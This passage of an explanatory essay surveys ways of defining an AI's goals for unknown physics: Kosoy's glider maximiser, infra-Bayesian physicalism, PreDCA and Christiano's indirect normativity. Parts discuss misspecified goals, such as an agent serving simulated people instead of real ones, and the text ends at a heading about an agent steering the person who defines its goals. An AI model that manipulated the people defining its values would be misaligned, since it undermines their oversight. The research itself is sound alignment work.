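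U needs an upper and a lower limit, because without them the average would almost always be infinite or undefined. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, but the largest number that a program of a given length can print grows faster than any computable function of that length. One reader doubted that human utility is bounded, since people might live forever in some universes. Kosoy answered that a bounded function can still reward endless life. For example, T years of life could score 1 − e^(−T/τ), which stays below 1 for any constant τ, while endless life scores 2.

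### A glider maximiser

Kosoy's model world is John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell, dead (0) or alive (1), has eight neighbours. *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability* (2022) gives the rules: a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and all other cells are dead at the next step. A glider is a small pattern that moves. It has five live cells, and after four steps it regains its shape one cell further along a diagonal. Here are the first steps of a glider in a 4-by-4 window, with only dead cells outside:

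```
t = 0     t = 1     t = 2
0100      0000      0000
0010      1010      0010
1110      0110      1010
0000      0100      0110
```

The glider maximiser is an agent that lives in the Game of Life. No influence spreads faster than one cell per step, so something that starts in a single cell can affect at most a 3-by-3 square after one step and a 5-by-5 square after two. This widening region is a forward light cone, V. The agent's utility function is

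U(h) = Σ β^t · n(h, t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where h is a history of the grid and n(h, t) is the number of gliders in V at time t. The constant β lies between 0 and 1 and makes later gliders count for less.

If β is 1/2, the glider above scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 over its three steps. A second glider would add 0.75 if it appeared at t = 1 and only 0.25 if it appeared at t = 2. The discount also keeps U bounded. In a cone that starts from one cell, the discounted number of cells is 1 + 9/2 + 25/4 + … = 34, and there can't be more gliders than cells. An agent with this goal would probably build guns, which *The Game of Life, Part I* (Gardner, 1970) defines as configurations that repeatedly shoot out moving objects such as gliders.

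### From one grid to every universe

So far the agent takes for granted that its universe is the Game of Life. To remove this assumption, Kosoy fixed an encoding, f, that pairs each history of V with exactly one binary sequence. The histories include those that break the rules, so every sequence x corresponds to some history h = f⁻¹(x), even if it looks like noise. The extended utility function is

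U*(x) = Σ β^t · ( n*(h, t) − c · b(h, t) ), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here n* counts only gliders whose cells obey the rules, b is the number of cells in V that break the rules at time t, and c is a positive constant.

Suppose f lists the cells row by row, one step after another. The history above then begins 0100 0010 1110 0000 and continues with 32 more bits for the next two steps. Let c be 0.1, and let all cells at t = 0 count as obeying the rules, since no step comes before them. Some possible 48-bit histories score as follows.

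| History | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The glider above | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 | 1.75 |
| The same, but the top left cell is alive at t = 2 | 1 + 1/2 + (1 − 0.1)/4 | 1.725 |
| The same, but the glider is missing a cell at t = 2 | 1 + 1/2 + (0 − 0.1)/4 | 1.475 |
| Every cell dead throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Noise without gliders, where half the cells break the rules at t = 1 and t = 2 | −0.8/2 − 0.8/4 | −0.6 |

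Because U* adds its terms instead of multiplying them, the agent doesn't act as if it expected its universe to follow the rules of the Game of Life, but it may still strongly prefer a universe that does. Replacing the noise in the table with dead cells raises the score by 0.6 without producing any gliders, so the agent has a reason to create blank grids. In an earlier sketch, Kosoy listed other ways to score the cells that break the rules. One was to give them no utility, which would remove this incentive.

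A reader asked whether U* could recognise a Game of Life running on his computer. Kosoy answered that the programs behind the measure handle the recognition. Some of them simulate our universe and run a decoder on it, as with Slepnev's string. Here the decoder reads the cells from the computer and prints them in the format of f, so U* can count the gliders. Kosoy expected this decoder to be fairly short because physical computers seem to store cell values in a natural way.

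The earlier dispute about decoder length applies here too. But a decoder that gets one bit wrong adds nothing to the probability of Slepnev's string, while the same error lowers U* only slightly.

### From gliders to people

Kosoy suggested that human preferences have a similar form. People describe the world mostly in terms of humans, their emotions and their interactions, and perhaps some elements of wild nature. She called this description an innate model, which is either genetic or acquired in early childhood. A utility function for human values would replace the Game of Life with the innate model, and gliders with the things people value.

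A UDT agent with such a goal would care about anything that a short program can decode into innate concepts. Kosoy's examples were biological humans and computer emulations of whole brains. She noted a slight resemblance to the novelist Greg Egan's dust theory, in which scattered dust counts as a mind if there is some way to read it as one. The Solomonoff measure gives less weight to readings with longer descriptions.

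This plan requires the builders to know how people picture the world but not what the world is made of. That is progress on the grounding problem, though the innate model is much harder to write down than the Game of Life. The Game of Life also has exact rules, so a cell either obeys them or doesn't. People's everyday picture of the world seldom determines what happens next. For example, a friend who hears an invitation may accept or decline. Testing whether a history obeys such a model would therefore rule out far fewer histories and let more false matches through.

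Records are still a problem, as they were for Slepnev's goal. U* depends only on the printed sequence, so a file that lists the successive grids counts as much as a computer that runs the game, provided their decoders are equally long. This would matter much more if the goal were about people instead of gliders.

### Does the detector carry all the difficulty?

One reader agreed that the goal should start from people's "native domain" but doubted that the formula worked. Explanations of the world have several levels, with physics at the bottom and gliders or people higher up. The reader thought that either f must find the high-level objects in the physics, which makes defining f most of the work, or the measure must favour programs that already contain the right levels.

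The reader doubted the second option for several reasons. Short programs will probably model only the physics, and any higher levels they contain may not be the ones humans use. The builders could count only programs that contain the Game of Life in exactly the right form, but some random noise could pass for such a history. The agent would also be relying on a very strange event, in which the game is directly part of physics and no cosmic ray ever disturbs it.

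Kosoy replied that the reader was treating x as a series of observations, as in ordinary prediction with the universal prior. In her construction, x has no fixed relation to any description of the universe. The measure includes programs that print raw physics and programs that apply each possible decoder to it. Only the programs that print the universe in a form that suits f affect the agent's choice.

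Her reply does show that f can be as plain as a row-by-row list. U* can also handle cosmic rays. If one flips a cell, the agent loses c once, discounted for that time, plus any effect of the flip on nearby gliders. Later steps still obey the rules as long as they follow from the altered grid. Raw noise is not a great danger either, because a glider in it counts after t = 0 only if all nine cells of a 3-by-3 block agree with the rules. Random cells do this on average once in 512 tries, and they would have to do it again at every step for the glider to last. A decoder could turn noise into any history, but it would usually have to contain most of that history, so it would be long and its output would be largely independent of the agent.

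A glider detector is easy to write, and the hard part is for the agent to work out which decoders its policy affects. If the goal is about people, the builders still have to write the innate model and a detector that works within it.

The same reader preferred to give the predictor a ready-made simulator of the Game of Life. A hypothesis that made good use of the simulator would be shorter than one that didn't. The builders could find the best hypothesis and see from its use of the simulator where the universe contains the game. But a hypothesis could include its own simulator with little extra length, especially if the real game differed slightly from the ready-made one. The reader suggested making the ready-made simulator need less computation, or giving it information about the game that isn't available elsewhere, but admitted that both tricks have serious flaws.

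### The choice of encoding

The builders could have chosen a different encoding. Kosoy compared three encodings. The first reads 0 as dead and 1 as alive, the second does the reverse, and the third makes a cell alive if the number of 1s so far is odd. The bits 0110 give the cells 0110 under the first encoding, 1001 under the second and 0100 under the third. The same history therefore corresponds to very different sequences, but Kosoy argued that the agent's action has nearly the same effect on the number of gliders in each case.

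Her reason is that a short program can convert one encoding into another, as a translator does for programming languages. Switching encodings changes the weight of any set of histories by at most a factor of about 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest converter. For a 10-bit converter, that factor is 1,024. If converting back also takes 10 bits, one universe's weight could rise by this factor while another's fell by it, changing the ratio between them by a factor of about a million.

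Kosoy considered the effect marginal and compared it to switching the programming language used to define the measure, which matters less as evidence comes in. The reader who had raised the problem of levels objected that evidence can't correct a utility function, and that an updateless agent doesn't revise its weights either.

The reader then described how someone could abuse the freedom to choose f to make the agent respond to each observation s with some silly action a(s). They could design f to give extra weight to histories in which the agent sees s and a(s) is the best response. Such an f needn't be much longer than the description of a. Kosoy agreed that the weights depend on f, but said that an equally complicated choice of programming language could produce the same silly action. The encoding is therefore one more choice that the builders have to make without evidence, rather than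 a new kind of danger.

### What the agent can do with a theory of physics

Averaging over all sequences is hopeless in practice, and real agents rely on theories of physics. Kosoy's sequel, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (2015), shows how an updateless agent might use a theory without updating on the evidence for it. The value of a policy π is

val(π) = E_L[ E(U) | the agent implements π ],

where E_L is again the average over unproved mathematics. Suppose the agent's observations have led it to a theory T. To simplify, Kosoy considered only how the agent should act after those observations, although a full UDT agent would choose its responses to all inputs together.

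One shortcut is to average only over the histories that T allows and treat every other universe as adding a constant, C, that the agent can't affect. T must then assign probabilities to starting conditions as well as laws. For a cellular automaton, T might give each cell an independent random starting state.

But the shortcut fails because T and U may describe the same universe in different formats. T might write live cells as 0 while U is defined for grids that write them as 1. U would then treat a grid containing gliders as full of broken rules. The sequences in the full average that matter most to the choice of policy are in U's format, and the shortcut leaves them out.

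Kosoy's repair adds a set R of short programs that rewrite T's histories in other formats:

val(π) ≈ C + Σ 2^−L(r) · E_L[ E_T(U(r(y))) | π ], summed over all programs r in R.

Here y is a history in T's format, and E_T averages over these histories. If the program that swaps 0s and 1s is 10 bits long, its weight is 1/1,024. This small weight applies equally to all policies, so the agent still picks the policy that makes the most gliders.

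The programs in R must take little computation to run, because an agent with limited computing power can't assume it knows how every calculation affects its estimates. It can safely treat its estimate of twice a number as twice its estimate of the number, since doubling takes almost no work. R must also be large enough to contain the right translation. Both conditions are easy to meet if T and U both describe the Game of Life. They may conflict if T describes a wave function and U describes people, because a program that translates one into the other may take too much computation. Squark also left for a later post the question of how a theory relates to the ordinary world the agent experiences.

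### Why the agent cares about the distant future

In this construction, the discount β^t makes the agent favor the near future much less than it appears to. If a program prints a universe from its beginning, adding an instruction to discard the first n steps makes step n of the universe step 0 of the output, where it is not discounted. The instruction adds about K(n) bits to the program's length, where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of n.

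The real weight of step t is therefore roughly

Σ 2^−K(n) · β^(t − n), summed over n from 0 to t.

When t is large, this is at least 2^−K(t), the term for n = t. A typical number near a million has a complexity of at most about 30 bits, so a glider at such a time has a weight of at least about one in a billion. With β = 1/2, the discount alone would give it a weight of 2^−1,000,000, which has about 300,000 zeros after the decimal point. Kosoy thought that 2^−K(t) falls more slowly than any computable discount with a finite total.

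Lowering β would not make the agent short-sighted. It would still care a lot about the distant future, especially distant times that are easy to describe.

### Belief or degree of caring?

Dai had suggested something similar in an earlier comment. He gave each part of a universe its own weight, so that moments that take more bits to specify have less. Kosoy replied that her construction didn't need separate weights for parts, because a part of a universe can be regarded as a universe in its own right. Eliezer Yudkowsky had called it "really suspicious" that later events should have less reality merely because they take more information to locate. Kosoy disagreed. Without some penalty for remote places, she argued, Boltzmann brains would dominate the agent's utility. (These are minds that form by chance from random fluctuations, given enough time and space.)

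Dai accepted that some penalty is necessary but saw no reason for this one. He wasn't sure that, in a universe that lasts forever, he should care far more about a remote period with a short description than about other similarly remote periods. He suspected that the measure only limits how much a being of finite complexity *can* care about each place, rather than determining how much it should. He found the measure plausible as a guide to how much to care mainly because nobody had a good alternative.

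Kosoy suggested that the weights could describe something real if a universal computer literally runs on random inputs and its outputs are the universes. Periods that are easy to describe would then often appear at the start of an output, so there would be more copies of them. Dai asked how anyone could know that reality is like this, or which universal computer it uses. He also asked why only the output should count. To print a universe from an enormously late moment onward, the computer first has to calculate everything before that moment. If the events inside this calculation mattered too, the easily described period would be a much smaller share of what the agent cares about.

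Kosoy said these questions were much easier to answer from the opposite point of view, which she credited to Coscott, another LessWrong contributor. On this view, the measure and the utility function have meaning only as a product. Doubling a universe's measure and halving its utilities changes nothing, as with the weights in Dai's theory. Switching to a different universal computer is another way of changing the utility function, and there is no fact about which computer is right.

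An agent that thinks this way can still act much as people do. In another discussion, someone asked Dai about a teacup turning into a pheasant, which happens somewhere if every mathematical structure exists. Dai answered that a UDT agent can no longer call the event improbable, but it can still be willing to bet a lot of money against it.

On the product view, the builders can't completely control what the agent cares about. Since U is bounded, a universe's importance to the agent can't exceed its measure times the largest possible size of U. The builders can make U small in places they consider overweighted, but Kosoy pointed out that a computable U can't fully remove the advantage of places with short definitions. To cancel it exactly, U would have to include the Kolmogorov complexity of each place, which no program can compute.

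## Could the goal be about which computations the universe runs?

Kosoy's 2015 goal scored a printed sequence, so it relied on decoders to turn a universe into the right format. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) instead defines the goal in terms of which programs the universe runs and what those programs return. For a goal about paperclips, the agent's builders write a program that simulates paperclips, and a general rule determines whether a given universe runs it. They don't have to describe a paperclip in terms of quarks or grid cells.

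Kosoy and Appel started by criticising agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses need long "bridge rules" to get from the laws of physics to the pixels of a camera. Bensinger's Cai needed similar links between tiles and colours. These rules can distort the agent's judgement. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description in terms of pixels, so AIXI takes seriously the idea that a constant of physics changes at that moment. In terms of particles, a camera under a towel is a complicated arrangement, and a law of physics that singled it out would be very long. Kosoy and Appel use "physicalist" for an agent that has hypotheses about the universe alone and looks for its own program there.

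### Beliefs that are sets

An agent inside a universe can't hold a complete description of it, so all its hypotheses may be wrong. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy discussed an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a rule the agent could learn. The agent assumes the bits on odd days are fair coin tosses, but they aren't. Its errors about the odd days can stop it from ever learning the rule for the even days.

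Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's earlier theory, replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions. The agent can have a definite hypothesis about the even days and allow every possible distribution for the odd ones. It scores each policy by its lowest expected utility across the set and picks the policy with the highest score. If a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, a bet that pays $10 on heads is worth $3 to the agent, so it prefers a sure $4.

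### A joint belief about physics and mathematics

A physicalist hypothesis covers two things. The first is a set Φ of possible physical histories, which can be about particles in one hypothesis and grid cells in another. The second is a set Γ of ways that mathematics could turn out. Each member of Γ assigns an output to every program on a fixed list. With two programs that each return one bit, Γ has four members. Only one of them is correct, but the agent may not know which. (A program that never halts also gets an output, which does no harm because no observation can contradict it.)

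The hypothesis Θ is a set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x), with y in Γ and x in Φ. It can link y and x. For example, if a computer is about to print a program's result, the agent may know that the printout will match the result without knowing either.

The bridge transform uses these links to determine which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe would look different if the program returned something else. The transform adds a third item, α, to each pair. α is the set of all members of Γ that the physical history leaves open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. If every member of α gives 63 as the answer, something in the universe computes 7 × 9, such as a calculator, a person, or 63 objects laid out in a 7-by-9 grid. If the members of α give different answers, nothing in the universe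 depends on the answer.

Formally, a distribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

- y is always a member of α.
- Take any function s from Γ to Γ and replace each y with s(y). Discard the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and drop α from the rest. The result belongs to Θ.

The second condition means that we can swap in any version of mathematics that α leaves open without contradicting the hypothesis. (Discarding triples can leave a total probability below 1, so Kosoy and Appel's sets also contain distributions that add up to less than 1.)

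### A universe with one lamp

Suppose the list contains a single program, r, which returns 0 or 1, so Γ is {0, 1}. The agent has no idea which value r returns. The universe consists of a lamp, which is on if r returns 1 and off if r returns 0, so the only possible pairs are (1, on) and (0, off).

When the lamp is on, α cannot be {0, 1}. If it were, we could swap 1 for 0 and the triple would still be valid, because 0 would be in α. But the swap would leave the pair (0, on), which the hypothesis rules out. So α must be {1}, and the universe runs r. If a coin toss controls the lamp instead, every swap leaves a permitted pair, so α can be {0, 1} and r may not be running.

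Kosoy and Appel proved a formula that also covers the cases in between. The highest probability the agent can give to r not running is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the lamp's behaviour under the two outputs. Here, d is the difference between the two chances of the lamp being on.

| Lamp | Chance of "on" if r returns 0 | Chance of "on" if r returns 1 | d | Highest probability that r isn't running |
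|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follows a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The faulty lamp behaves as if it showed the output half the time and otherwise ignored r, coming on with probability 0.4.

The transform works only because the agent leaves the probability of each output open. A single distribution would fix those probabilities, and swapping one output for the other would change them, so no swap would meet the second condition. Kosoy told a reader that with ordinary probabilities, almost every program would count as always running.

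### Does a rock run every program?

A goal about which computations the universe runs would be useless if every object ran every computation, and some philosophers have argued that this is nearly the case. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every finite automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton might alternate between states A and B for seven minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states in the odd minutes "A" and its states in the even minutes "B". The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of the program. If these arguments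 are right, an agent with the goal of running happy minds could count a wall as already running them and do nothing more.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's labels fit only what the rock happened to do. He argued that a system runs an automaton only if it would also make the right transitions from other states. Chalmers conceded that a rock with a clock and a dial could meet this condition for automata without inputs. He therefore also required the computation's state to have separate parts, each matched to its own part of the physical system, with the physical parts affecting one another as the computation's parts do.

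The bridge transform also relies on counterfactuals, but it varies the program's output instead of the rock's state. If WordStar returned something different, the molecules in Searle's wall would move exactly as before, and only the labels would have to change. The wall is therefore like the lamp that follows a coin toss. The transform doesn't require a matching between physical and computational states, so nobody can choose a convenient one.

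However, the transform takes the links between physics and mathematics from the hypothesis, and some hypothesis will make the wall's molecules depend on WordStar. The agent must assign that hypothesis a low probability because it adds a whole word processor to the laws of physics. This requires a prior that favours simple hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel left finding a natural one to future work.

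The old problem also remains for facts the agent is sure of. If Θ contains only pairs in which 2 + 2 = 4, every physical history counts as computing that sum. Kosoy and Appel suggested that this may not make it subjective which computations a universe runs, because the agent is part of the universe. Once the agent has learned a fact, the physical universe contains that fact, and anyone who knows what the agent has learned should agree. They had no formal version of this argument.

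### Goals about programs

The agent's utility function scores pairs (y, α), where y is what programs return and α is which programs the universe runs. (Kosoy and Appel use losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed.) The physical history x is no longer an input. Kosoy's solution to the problem of ontology is to declare (y, α) the right ontology for values and then translate other goals into it. When a reader asked how Φ was supposed to solve the problem, she answered that it wasn't meant to.

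For instance, the builders specify the glider maximiser by supplying a program for the update rule of the Game of Life. A piece of the game's history counts as real if it includes everything that led up to each part of it and the universe runs the update rule at every step. The agent scores each real piece by assuming the worst about whatever comes after it, and gives the universe the highest of these scores.

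To specify diamonds, the builders replace the Game of Life with a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition, such as classical chemistry or quantum mechanics. The two definitions might cover the same things in our universe but different things elsewhere, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. They didn't know what to do if the theory involves chance. For human values, they imagined using a "theory of people" that is implicit in our brains. Nobody has written down this theory or the innate model in Kosoy's earlier proposal.

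This approach makes a simulated thing as good as a real one. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist paperclip maximiser wants the universe to run a simulation of a world with many paperclips. A computer simulating a warehouse full of paperclips would satisfy that goal as well as a real warehouse, and probably takes fewer resources. People who want an agent to make wire paperclips can't express that preference in this kind of goal. The problem may be less serious for goals about minds, since many people would accept that a simulated person matters. Kosoy said that some people will find the view objectionable, while others will find it liberating because they no longer have to care whether they live in a simulation.

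Running the same computation again also adds nothing. Two servers in different rooms might seem to contain two copies of an AI, but it is harder to say how many copies are on one server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. Kosoy saw no clear boundary between these cases, so in her theory a program either runs on a given input or doesn't, and there is no number of copies. This settles the puzzle of the copied lottery winner, whose identical copies count once, but it also means that a second identical run of a happy life has no value.

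### Newcomb's problem and false memories

The agent finds itself in the universe with a test that uses the text of its own program, G, and replaces the bridge rules. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent asks whether the universe would look different if G, given a red room as input, raised its left hand instead of its right. If so, then under that hypothesis the universe runs G on that input.

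The agent evaluates a policy by keeping only the possibilities in which G follows it, then taking the lowest expected utility. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is reliable, so the large box is full in every possibility where G takes only that box and empty whenever G takes both. The agent therefore takes only the large box, as UDT does. It also fixes its whole policy in advance. Ogren describes its reasoning as functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is used.

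The agent differs from a UDT agent when someone runs G on made-up memories. A UDT agent counts the effects of its response in that run like any others. Kosoy and Appel objected that such an agent can't rely on its memory, and so isn't guaranteed to learn. In a definition they called tentative, they therefore apply the policy only to inputs with a real history, where the universe also ran G at each earlier point and G took the recorded actions. Sleep or anaesthesia doesn't break such a history, because only the sequence of observations and actions has to be continuous.

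Counterfactual Mugging poses a different problem if Omega makes its prediction by running G. On this theory, the agent then really experiences being asked for money in the simulation, and a selfish agent may count the simulated loss as its own. Kosoy and Appel expected that an unselfish goal could avoid this problem, for example by counting only copies outside simulations, but they left the details for later.

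Kosoy has since sketched a version of the agent that learns mathematics by running experiments on a computer. She considered a repeated Counterfactual Mugging in which an unknown mathematical fact replaces the coin. Her agent would keep paying if each round used a new fact, but not if every round used the same one. An agent that always judged by its original prior would pay in both cases. Kosoy accepted that she could be accused of giving up some updatelessness, but thought doing so was justified.

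### The monotonicity principle

In the lamp example, the transform limited how sure the agent could be in each case that r was *not* running, but not how sure it could be that r was running. Even if a lamp follows a coin toss, its microscopic details might depend on r. A hypothesis about tennis balls can turn out to be a rough version of one about atoms, which can itself be a rough version of a finer one. Since the agent can never rule out a finer description, it can never rule out that a program is running.

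This limits the goals the agent can have. Suppose its builders assign a utility of −10 to running a program that simulates a suffering person and 0 to not running it. The agent judges by the worst case, and in the worst case the program is running whatever the agent does. Every policy scores −10, so the agent has no reason to prevent the suffering. Kosoy and Appel proved that any utility function that penalises programs for running gives the same results as one that doesn't. They therefore required that running more programs never lowers utility, and called this the monotonicity principle.

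In an example from Kosoy's replies to readers, an agent cares only about experiencing a red room and experiencing a green room. The principle requires

U(neither) ≤ U(red) ≤ U(both) and U(neither) ≤ U(green) ≤ U(both).

The agent may prefer red to green, but it can't prefer seeing neither room to seeing one of them. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make things worse. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. A reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know," when asked how the theory could then describe humans.

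Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses:

- Humans may not be physicalist agents, since evolution had no need to make them so.
- The formalism may be wrong.
- No agent can be certain that death is the end, so people who prefer death to some fates may have a prior that favours an afterlife.
- People could simply accept the principle.

They thought the practical damage might be small. An AI with a monotonic version of someone's goal would choose wrongly between destruction and something worse, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone badly wrong. They were more worried about an AI that serves several people by creating a separate world for each. It might give Alice a world that Bob considers an atrocity, because under the principle, the atrocity can't count against the plan.

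### The conservative bridge transform

In 2025, Ogren presented a repair, with mathematics by Kosoy. The "conservative" transform starts from the results allowed by the original transform in which α is as large as possible, so that the universe runs no more than it has to. It then adds only what a consistent belief requires. For the lamp that follows a coin toss, the agent now concludes that r isn't running. It can therefore prefer that a program not run, and the monotonicity principle no longer applies. A selfish agent can also care about all its different experiences, whereas in Kosoy and Appel's version it cared only about its best-off copy.

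The repair gives up a property they wanted to keep, which is that learning something should only remove possibilities. Ogren gives a counterexample with two versions of mathematics, 1 and 2, and one physical history. An agent that knows nothing about how they are connected concludes that physics leaves both versions open. If it then learns that version 1 is correct, it concludes that physics leaves only version 1 open, a possibility that its earlier belief had excluded. So the new transform treats complete ignorance about a connection as certainty that there is none. Kosoy still thinks the old principle reflects a real limit, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

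Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Such a theory would include regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than one that knew the truth from the start. Appel and others have published such bounds for agents whose models are sets of distributions, according to Kosoy's list of posts, but physicalist agents still need their own. The physicalist framework also needed to be extended to quantum physics, because Kosoy and Appel assumed a universe with definite states. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* attempts this and describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

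### Finding a particular person's goals

All physicalist agents score the same kind of object, (y, α). In principle, an AI could therefore adopt a person's utility function unchanged, even if its senses and limbs are nothing like the person's. The builders themselves would then not have to write the theory of people, but the AI would have to find the person in its model of the universe and work out what they want.

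Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence offers a way to do the second part. It defines the intelligence of a program G as the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline distribution does at least as well as G by a given utility function. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, G scores 10 bits. The measure can also be used in reverse, to look for a simple utility function by which a person's behaviour scores highly.

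Kosoy built this idea into a protocol called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from running. It picks out the user among them, infers the user's utility function from their behaviour and then pursues it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes the protocol under a new name, Physicalist Superimitation, and calls it "hypothesized". Because people make systematic mistakes, the AI may infer the wrong goal. For example, the behaviour of someone who always overspends may fit a goal of being in debt better than it fits what they want.

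People may also not be physicalist agents at all, as the first response to the monotonicity principle suggests. For that case, Kosoy proposed a "transcartesian" agent, which gives the user, but not itself, a special place in the universe. Each of its hypotheses must include a map from physical histories to the user's actions and observations, and its goal can be any function of these. The monotonicity principle doesn't restrict such a goal, but the map is a bridge rule, with all the problems that the theory was meant to avoid. For example, the AI might believe that the user lives in a simulation, because that makes the map shorter. Kosoy didn't regard this as a failure of alignment, since the user would find the same hypothesis just as convincing.

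## Could the goal be whatever a person would conclude after long reflection?

Kosoy's protocol requires an AI to find its user somewhere in the universe before it can adopt the user's goals. If the builders put a mathematical description of a person into the goal itself, the agent doesn't need to search. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives such a goal, defining utility as the number that one particular person would settle on after thinking for as long as they liked with an unlimited computer. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a way to find out what is good rather than stating what is good directly.

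As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precise goal that didn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions. He still didn't think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

### From a person to a number

The builders first show a person a long series of inputs, such as messages on a screen, and record each response, perhaps along with brain scans. They then define H as the simplest program that gives the recorded responses to the recorded inputs. Nobody has to find H, because the goal only has to define it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to write down but very hard to calculate.

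Next, the builders describe an imaginary computer, T, with unlimited speed and memory. The definition of a Turing machine would do, or a specification of the Python language without a memory limit. H and T then exchange messages, which one can write as

y_k = H(x_1, …, x_k),

x_(k+1) = T(y_1, …, y_k).

Here x_1 is a fixed opening message, y_k is the person's k-th command and x_(k+1) is the computer's reply. The exchange ends when the person gives the command "return u", where u is a number between 0 and 1, and the utility U is set to u. The person might ask for a text editor, spend a century writing a program, run it and return the result.

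If the person accidentally starts a program that never ends, U is undefined. T could stop every program after a million years of running time, but Christiano wanted the person to eventually be able to run calculations of any length. A reader of his LessWrong post *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* suggested keeping the limit and giving T an oracle that reports in a single step whether a program will halt. The oracle would make U somewhat harder for the agent to reason about.

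### What the person takes over

The finished expression contains the record's bits, a programming language and the definition of T. It has no free variables, so it can serve as a utility definition for an updateless agent. The builders already have the record as a file and can paste it in, so the agent doesn't need to find the person in any world-program.

The person in the definition has to solve the grounding problem. With T, they could run every short world-program and search for histories that contain the record of their own brain. They could then examine those worlds and their physics until they had a rule for counting paperclips or people there. H should be able to recognise familiar things under unfamiliar physics, because the person can.

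Some of these worlds contain the agent. If the person's last program checks what happens in them and returns a high number when people are doing well, U depends on the agent's decisions. Christiano expected the simulated people to watch the agent as it reasoned about them and to set the number based on what they saw. By rewarding the right behaviour, they could get the agent to replace itself with a different kind of agent.

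The person can also take over the choice of prior and decision theory. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano replaced the utility of a possible world with

U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

For an updateless agent, a would be a whole policy. Whoever reflects has to consider what a leads to, but only needs to be as wise as the agent, since consequences the agent can't foresee can't guide its choice. The agent still has to estimate U′ before anyone has reflected, so it needs some beliefs and some rule for choosing from the start. A participant in the 2012 discussion wanted these starting principles to allow for fundamental correction later.

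*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to Christiano's post, objected that he had formalised a safe way to leave the extrapolation to simulated people without explaining how to do it. It proposed identifying the human decision procedure through neuroscience, idealising it by its own standards, and giving the agent the resulting utility function. The builders would learn more about human values this way, but they would still have to express the result for a universe whose physics they don't know.

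### Is H really the person?

The simplest program that fits the record may not describe a person at all. Christiano had warned in 2011 that if the universe has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour will consist mostly of that description. As in Xu's typing example, a program that simulates the universe and copies the keystrokes may be far shorter than a model of the person, and it fits the record perfectly. But it ignores its inputs. In the exchange with T, it would go on printing whatever the person typed after the recording ended, and T would try to run their emails as commands. (Anyone able to manipulate the universal prior could interfere here too.)

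Christiano worried less about small errors in H. A slightly damaged model of a mind makes bad predictions, so a good record rules it out quickly. He also thought a rough model might be enough if the person only has to give an instruction like "do whatever people want", rather than state what people want.

The builders could avoid searching for the simplest program by supplying their own model of the brain, but they would then have to decide what to leave out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But people's sympathy for others may depend on knowing what hunger is like. The post argues that every such decision is also a decision about ethics.

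Even a perfect copy of the person might not reflect well. One reader of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* expected someone who had to spend the rest of their life on a moral question to become resentful and perhaps give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that the person could use T to build a pleasant place to live and create a community of copies or other people. The reader then worried that early choices about this place would affect everything that followed, or that the person would create an attractive companion and put off the work forever. Another reader thought it far too hard for one person to organise a society of copies while keeping their own values from drifting.

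The search for Earth is also a moral problem for the person. Running every short program would create worlds full of suffering, and one commenter argued that no moral person would do it. In reality nobody runs H or T, so nobody suffers, but the person in the definition still has to decide whether to run the search. Christiano noted that anyone with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise their situation was hypothetical, which might change their view of how much hypothetical people matter. The change could be for the worse, because a person who concluded that everyone should pursue their own interests could have the agent serve the simulated people instead of the biological ones.

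Different people, settings and lengths of reflection could lead to different numbers. *On the limits of idealized values* lists this indeterminacy as a problem with treating idealised values as the standard for what one should value. People can instead choose how much authority to give the results of different processes. If that is right, choosing H and T is partly a choice of values, which the builders have to make before the reflection begins.

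### Can the agent steer the person?

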